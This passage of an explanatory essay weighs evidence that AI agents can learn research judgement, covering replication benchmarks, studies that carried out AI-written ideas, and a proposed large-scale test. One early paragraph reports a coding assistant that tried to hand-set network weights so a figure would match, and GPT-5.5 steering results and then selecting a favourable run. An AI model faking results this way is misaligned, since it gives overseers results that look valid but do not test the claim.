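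The trained agent, Faraday, has 27 billion parameters and directs a much larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which writes the code. Falck and colleagues compared it with GPT-5.5 working alone and with Claude Opus 4.8. Faraday received the highest average score on 73% of the machine-learning tasks, but it had trained on these tasks. On 68 unfamiliar tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences, it came first on 60%, compared with the roughly one third expected if all three agents were equally good.

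Tactical taste includes knowing which shortcuts would make an experiment meaningless. One task was to reproduce a figure in which neural networks learn to produce rhythmic pulses. When the networks failed to learn at first, Faraday's coding assistant tried to set their connections by hand, which would have produced the right figure without testing whether a network can learn the rhythm. Faraday stopped it and found a way to make the training work. GPT-5.5 on its own steered the network towards the expected behaviour and then selected a favourable version.

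Over 24 rounds, Claude rewrote GPT-5.5's instructions after reading the judge's comments on earlier attempts. The final prompt listed the specific mistakes, but GPT-5.5 did hardly any better. Whatever Faraday learned seems hard to pass on as written advice, much like the tacit knowledge that students may get from their mentors.

It is less certain that human researchers would see the same improvement. Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank attempts at ten tasks, chosen because their rubric judge disagreed with a simpler AI judge. The rank correlation between the rubric judge and the experts was 0.19, and between two experts it was 0.30. With this measure, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is

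(1 + correlation) / 2

or about 60% for the judge and an expert and 65% for two experts. In another study, experts ranked Faraday above both competitors in 29 of 41 cases, but only on tasks where the judge had already put it well ahead. This confirms some of the judge's clearest verdicts without showing that experts prefer Faraday overall.

Replication also leaves out most of strategic taste, because the original researchers have already chosen the question, found a method and discovered that it worked. Falck and colleagues picked well-known papers so that experts could rate the attempts more easily. The results of such papers usually hold up, so the agent probably met few claims it should have abandoned. An agent could therefore do very well on Replica and still spend four months on the compression project.

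Falck and colleagues regard replication as a first step towards original research, as it is for many students. To see whether Faraday could go beyond replication, they had Claude invent 20 variations on existing tasks, each with either a new dataset or a new claim. The judge preferred Faraday's work to GPT-5.5's on 19 of them. But Claude had supplied the claims, so Faraday did not have to find a question. Nobody checked the judge's verdicts on these tasks against human opinion.

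### Solving problems that someone else chose

Mathematics shows that AI can get much better at solving problems without choosing them. In October 2026, OpenAI published several hundred mathematics papers by an AI model that was given problems mathematicians had already judged worth solving. A proof can be checked as soon as it is finished, however long the problem has been open. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that humans will still have deep work to do until AI can learn which questions to ask and invent new fields.

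Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without being able to ask powerful questions. He thinks AI research needs that ability even less, because laboratories mostly want methods that measurably improve their models and care little about theory for its own sake. If he is right, agents could do much of AI research by trying enormous numbers of modest ideas, as they did on the weak-to-strong problem.

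Cindy Wu objected that defining a good measure is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that AI research already has many measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. A laboratory could use these to reject many useless ideas, but not to work out which small experiment will predict success on a large model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues expect the bottleneck in their own field to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can improve without overfitting. A thousand agents told to maximise savings on a small model might all produce versions of the compression project.

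### From short tasks to long ones

In June 2026, Patel was more doubtful about what short tasks can teach. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a thousand copies of a model can start from the same point, try different things and compare the results. Programming tasks allow this. Shopping on a real website is checkable, since anyone can see whether the order arrived, but it isn't grindable because the site would block a thousand automated customers. Building a business is even less grindable, since the result may take years and nobody can rerun those years with one decision changed.

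AI research falls somewhere in between. A laboratory can copy the compression project's code and data and start again with a different method, so researchers can practice on the project repeatedly, at some expense. But the laboratory can't rerun other researchers' decisions about whether the method is useful to them. Patel's argument therefore counts more against learning to choose problems than against learning to make a chosen method work.

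AI companies are betting that skills learned on many short tasks will extend to long ones. Patel calls this an open question. He sees a warning in a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models may do worse on long texts if they trained only on short ones, though he concedes that he may be reading too much into it. Amodei's remark is about the length of texts, which is different from the length of tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats the number of steps a task requires as independent of the amount of text a model can attend to.

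Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, says in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that reinforcement learning already generalises in practice. He thinks it possible but unlikely that a lasting gap between training tasks and the real world will hold AI back. Amodei has also said that models generalise well beyond tasks with checkable answers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mostly agrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, but adds that models tend to do less well on tasks without checkable answers than on the kinds of task they trained on.

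In a controlled experiment in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a small model learned four-step tasks perfectly but completed only a quarter of eight-step tasks and no sixteen-step tasks. Longer tasks offer more chances for a mistake, but the model also had not learned a skill that it could simply apply more times. Even when all the earlier steps were correct, it chose the right next step only 69% of the time in eight-step tasks and 50% in sixteen-step ones.

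Training on the longer tasks fixed this. It showed the model the right action at each step, so the model needed examples of long tasks but did not have to learn from the outcomes of its own attempts. If research works the same way, a learner might need to see the later weeks of long projects but not have to carry them out itself. But these tasks were far simpler than research, and a researcher deciding what to do in the sixth week has no list of correct actions.

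More gradual increases in length seem to work better. *KLong* (2026) trained an agent by reinforcement learning with progressively longer time limits, and the agent did well on extremely long tasks and on other programming tasks. Falck and colleagues also started with a limit of 30 minutes and later raised it to an hour. They then tested Faraday on eight full-scale replications that took up to eight hours and eight graphics chips. It scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on average and won five of the eight. This is encouraging, but if the two agents were equally good, Faraday would still have a more than one-in-three chance of winning at least five. The compression project, at four months of full-time work, is about 700 hours long, so the step up to it from eight hours is much larger than the step from one hour to eight.

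Training on longer runs can also do harm. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on runs of different lengths. Those trained on the longest runs recovered best from setbacks, but they kept working on tasks they had already solved. An agent would write a working program, notice a small formatting flaw, and break the program while trying to fix the flaw. On one task, the agent trained on the longest runs succeeded in three of eight attempts, compared with five of eight for an agent trained on runs half as long.

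Learning strategic taste from short experiments also depends on how well their results predict those of long projects. Suppose a laboratory runs a one-day test on 100 compression methods, ten of which would work on large models. The test passes nine of those ten and 18 of the other 90. Of the methods that pass, 33% would work, compared with 10% of all 100, which is very useful for a day's work on each. But a learner rewarded for passing the test gets the same reward for all 27 methods, so it can't learn what distinguishes the nine that would work. A second test on medium-sized models might separate them, but the laboratory won't know how far to trust either test until someone tries some of the methods on large models. Someone other than the learner can do this, and the results would help everyone who uses the tests afterwards.

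## Whether well-judged ideas succeed when carried out

A learner can match experts' preferences, satisfy a rubric or predict citations and still choose projects that fail. To find out whether taste can be learned from any of these signals, someone has to carry out the ideas and check whether those that looked good in advance do better than the others. This is expensive, so few researchers have tried it.

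### Carrying out 43 ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared research ideas from people and from an AI agent. Forty-nine researchers each wrote one idea for a new way of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote thousands of ideas on the same topics and ranked them. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in the same style to hide who had written them. Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the ideas before anyone had tried them. They rated the AI ideas as more novel (5.6 out of 10 on average, against 4.8 for the human ideas), but their ratings of feasibility and expected effectiveness did not clearly differ.

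The same team then had people try them. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers, who carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ones. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea from among them, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They had three months, and spent an average of 113 hours on each human idea and 94 on each AI idea. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the proposed method. Each wrote a short paper, and 58 reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from scored the papers and code. The average scores out of 10 were:

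| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas went from leading to trailing on every measure. With so few projects, the final differences could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that the human ideas were better. But the AI ideas' scores clearly fell further, by 2.0 points overall compared with 0.6 for the human ideas.

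Poor implementation probably doesn't explain why the AI ideas' scores fell further than the human ideas' scores. Reviewers gave both groups of projects the same average score for code quality, and nearly the same score for following the original idea. Cost-cutting did weaken some AI ideas. Six had called for people to assess a model's outputs, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead. One reviewer had been enthusiastic about a plan to use native speakers, and a later reviewer criticised the project for lacking human evaluation. However, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further when Si and colleagues excluded those six.

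Neither group did well in absolute terms. On the reviewers' scale, an overall score of 4 meant rejection from a major conference, though several of the researchers later developed their projects into submissions.

### What the first reviewers missed

Before the ideas were carried out, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". In terms of the rule for when to abandon a project, they were in effect estimating V, the value of success, and paying little attention to p, its probability. In the 2024 study, overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the first reviewers had mostly overlooked.

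The early scores also poorly predicted which ideas would do best within each group. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. The correlation for excitement scores on AI ideas was −0.32. With 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas, each figure has a margin of error of 0.4 or more, so a moderate positive relation is still possible.

Noisy ratings would also hide part of any real relation. If two sets of scores have reliabilities r₁ and r₂ (the shares of their variation that reflect real differences between ideas), then

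observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

With reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.24. The experts may therefore have had some foresight, but it would have been hard to extract by training a model on their individual scores.

The reviewers shared a bias towards the AI ideas, so averaging more reviews would not correct their overestimate. A model trained to imitate these reviewers would have learned to favour the AI ideas, which did no better than the human ones when carried out. The same could have happened to Scientific Thinker, because only language models have judged its proposals.

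The first reviewers had published 15 papers each on average, so they had plenty of feedback from finished projects, but it did not prevent the mistake. One possible reason is that they were used to human proposals, in which a detailed and confident plan may show that the author has thought hard about the problem. A language model can write such a plan for almost any idea, so the plan may no longer be what Kahneman and Klein call a valid cue.

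Recorded results may be a better training signal than first impressions. Wen and colleagues tested their predictor on unpublished ideas from these projects. Its modest success is weak evidence, but they at least designed it to predict whether ideas would succeed when carried out, a question the reviewers had tended to skip.

### How far the result generalises

Some of the fall in the AI ideas' scores was probably due to luck in their early ratings. The 24 AI ideas that researchers carried out had an average expected effectiveness of 6.0, while AI ideas in the 2024 study averaged about 5.5. The 19 human ideas started slightly below the human average, at 4.8 against 5.1. If luck affected these early ratings, a second set of reviewers would have moved the scores back towards the average whatever the experiments showed. The AI ideas' effectiveness fell 1.8 points further than the human ideas'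 when measured from each group's early ratings, but about 1.1 points further when measured from the 2024 averages. Luck could therefore explain around two-fifths of the difference. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) attributes the gap to both the ideas and the people judging them, rather than to changes made during execution.

*How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the original study compared an AI that sampled many ideas with people who submitted one each. The agent wrote 4,000 ideas per topic, of which about 200 were distinct, and put forward those it ranked highest. If the ranking favored exciting proposals, as the reviewers did, it would have selected the ideas they were most likely to overrate. Most of the people thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it around the top 43% of their past ideas. The study therefore can't show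 how the best human ideas would compare with the best AI ones.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also far behind current models. Kanke found large differences even among recent models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed most of the small experiments that were non-obvious and went beyond the source paper. All the ideas in the execution study were about prompting, which is easy to test. In economics, *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared research by AI and by people, and found that the AI work scored 2.23 standard deviations lower on the quality of its ideas and 0.90 lower on their execution.

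### Comparing proposals with later research

At about 100 hours each, carrying out 90,000 proposals would take thousands of years. Zhong and colleagues instead compared their AI-written proposals with what human researchers published the following year. For citations, they measured the overlap between a proposal and its closest human paper as

sources cited by both / sources cited by either

A language model judged how similar the ideas were by comparing summaries of their problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution. Features on which papers rarely match counted for more. Comparing the human papers with each other in the same way gave a human baseline.

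On average, the AI proposals reached about 26% of the human level for citations and 18% for ideas. The 18% is relative to a low baseline, because researchers rarely match each other's ideas either. By this weighted measure, other human papers covered about 12% of a typical paper's idea, and AI proposals covered about 2%. The human authors also had the advantage of being able to read work that came out during 2026, while the agents could retrieve nothing published after 2025. Matching rose only slightly when Zhong and colleagues increased some sets from 300 proposals to as many as there were human papers, up to 17 times more, so the number of proposals was not the main problem.

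The proposals differed from the papers mostly in approach. One human paper addressed a problem with language models that use only a few parts of their network for each word. When memory is short, the computer has to keep fetching parts from slow storage. The researchers retrained the model to reuse parts it had used recently. An AI proposal on the same problem would leave the model unchanged and predict which parts it needs from the topic of the prompt. The paper reported faster output, but nobody has run the proposal, so it could be worse or just different.

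*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compared the AI idea closest to each human paper with a checklist of the authors' decisions. These ideas fully matched 42% of the items about the problem but only 12% of those about the method.

### Whether departing from the community is a fault

Zhong and colleagues say that matching measures agreement with a community, not merit. Their results support this. Llama 4 Scout, an older model from Meta, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest ratings from expert reviewers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the models that matched the fewest, yet its overall rating was 47 out of 100, almost the same as the human papers' 49.

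The expert review covered 96 proposals and 96 human papers. Compared with the papers, the proposals did worst on expected success:

| | Human papers | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 63 | 58 |
| Feasibility | 75 | 64 |
| Expected success | 71 | 50 |

The comparison with human papers is unfair, so this result may not show the same weakness that appeared when people carried out AI ideas, although it looks similar. Reviewers read the abstracts of the human papers, which often report that the method worked, and this makes it easy to expect success. Reviewers also guessed that 86% of the proposals came from an AI, so the review was not very blind in practice.

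A comparison among the AI proposals avoids both problems. Proposals that matched a human paper scored 54 for expected success, compared with 47 for those that matched none. The difference is less than a third of a step on the reviewers' five-step scale, and with 48 proposals in each group, it could easily be chance. It is only slight evidence that the unusual proposals were worse.

Several groups may have tried an unpublished idea and dropped it without leaving a record. But this possibility is less of a concern for an idea that few people have had the chance to try. Strategic taste is most valuable when it leads to a good direction that others have missed, and rewarding a learner for matching the community would give it no incentive to look for such directions.

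*HindSight*, Jiang's method for scoring ideas by the success of similar later papers, has this problem built in. Jiang gave each later paper a score of

0.6 × citations (scaled from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if it appeared at a leading conference

and gave each idea the score of its best match, or zero if nothing was similar enough. The ideas based on reading scored higher than the others mostly because more of them found any match at all (81% against 42%). Among ideas with a match, the averages were about 0.37 and 0.28. *HindSight* therefore measures mainly whether other researchers went on to do something similar.

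Jiang's example of a clear success is an idea resembling IP-Adapter, a popular method for controlling image generators with pictures. IP-Adapter appeared in August 2023, before the model's training data ended, so the model may have reproduced the idea from its training data rather than predicted it.

Still, *HindSight* gives another reason to distrust exciting proposals. Among the ideas based on reading, those a language-model judge considered more novel tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.29), and those it considered more feasible tended to score higher (0.25). The judge gave 8 out of 10 to a proposed game-theoretic framework for making several AI agents behave well, but the proposal was too vague to match any paper. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found that language models and experts disagreed strongly about novelty. The models preferred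 the best research questions written by GPT-5.5, while the experts often described AI-written questions as small changes to existing work.

### A decisive test

No one has yet trained models on different signals and then carried out the projects they choose. A laboratory could do this with copies of one model, training each on a different signal: experts' preferences, graded plans, citation records, past experimental results (as Mule and colleagues did) and short experiments. Another copy would learn from the results of its own months-long projects, and one would get no extra training. The copy trained on long projects would be the most expensive, but without it the laboratory could not tell whether long projects teach something the other signals don't.

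All the copies would choose from the same set of new proposals, so the test measured their choices and not their writing. The laboratory would randomly assign the chosen projects to researchers who did not know which copy had picked them. It should also carry out some proposals that every copy rejected, in case they all missed a good idea. Some projects would need to last long enough for early results to mislead, as they did in the compression project.

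The measure of success must not favour one of the copies. If experts reviewed the finished papers, the copy trained on experts' preferences might win because it had learned what experts like. Citation counts would favour the copy trained on citation records. A fairer measure would be whether another team can make the method work on new data and larger models.

One attempt at a project is also weak evidence about the idea behind it. *IdeaScientist* (2026) warns that execution mixes the quality of an idea with the skill of whoever implements it. If implementations of the same idea vary as much as different ideas do, then the share of the variation in average scores that comes from the ideas is

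k / (k + 1)

where k is the number of independent implementations. One implementation gives 50%, and three give 75%. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) recommends fresh implementations for this reason. It found some evidence that a program selected for its high score does better than new programs based on the same idea, though mostly on a few tasks. Its main comparisons did not show a clear benefit from combining several implementations, so a laboratory would have to find out in a pilot study how many it needs.

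The test would have to be much larger than the one with 43 projects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups' average scores, each group needs roughly

16 × (s / d)²

projects, where s is the standard deviation of the scores. The ideas' overall scores in the 2024 study had a standard deviation of about 1.2. Detecting a difference of half a point would take about 92 projects per group, or 9,500 hours of work at the execution study's average of 103 hours each. For seven copies of the model, that is about 33 years of full-time work, even with only one implementation per project. Copies that chose the same project could share its result, which would reduce the total.

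AI agents could do much of the work of carrying out ideas, but they might favour ideas that are easy to program, as a model did when researchers trained it on the results of its own ideas. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) describes a small test in which one automated research system attempted to turn ten ideas from each of several methods into short research reports. A language model then compared the reports without knowing which method had produced the ideas. Ten ideas per method are enough to detect only a very large difference, and the study compared ways of generating ideas rather than ways of learning taste.

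The strong claim would be false if the copy trained on past results or short experiments and the copy trained on long projects chose projects that succeeded about equally often, and both clearly beat the untrained copy. If only the copy trained on long projects beat the untrained one, that would be the best evidence so far for the claim, though not proof.
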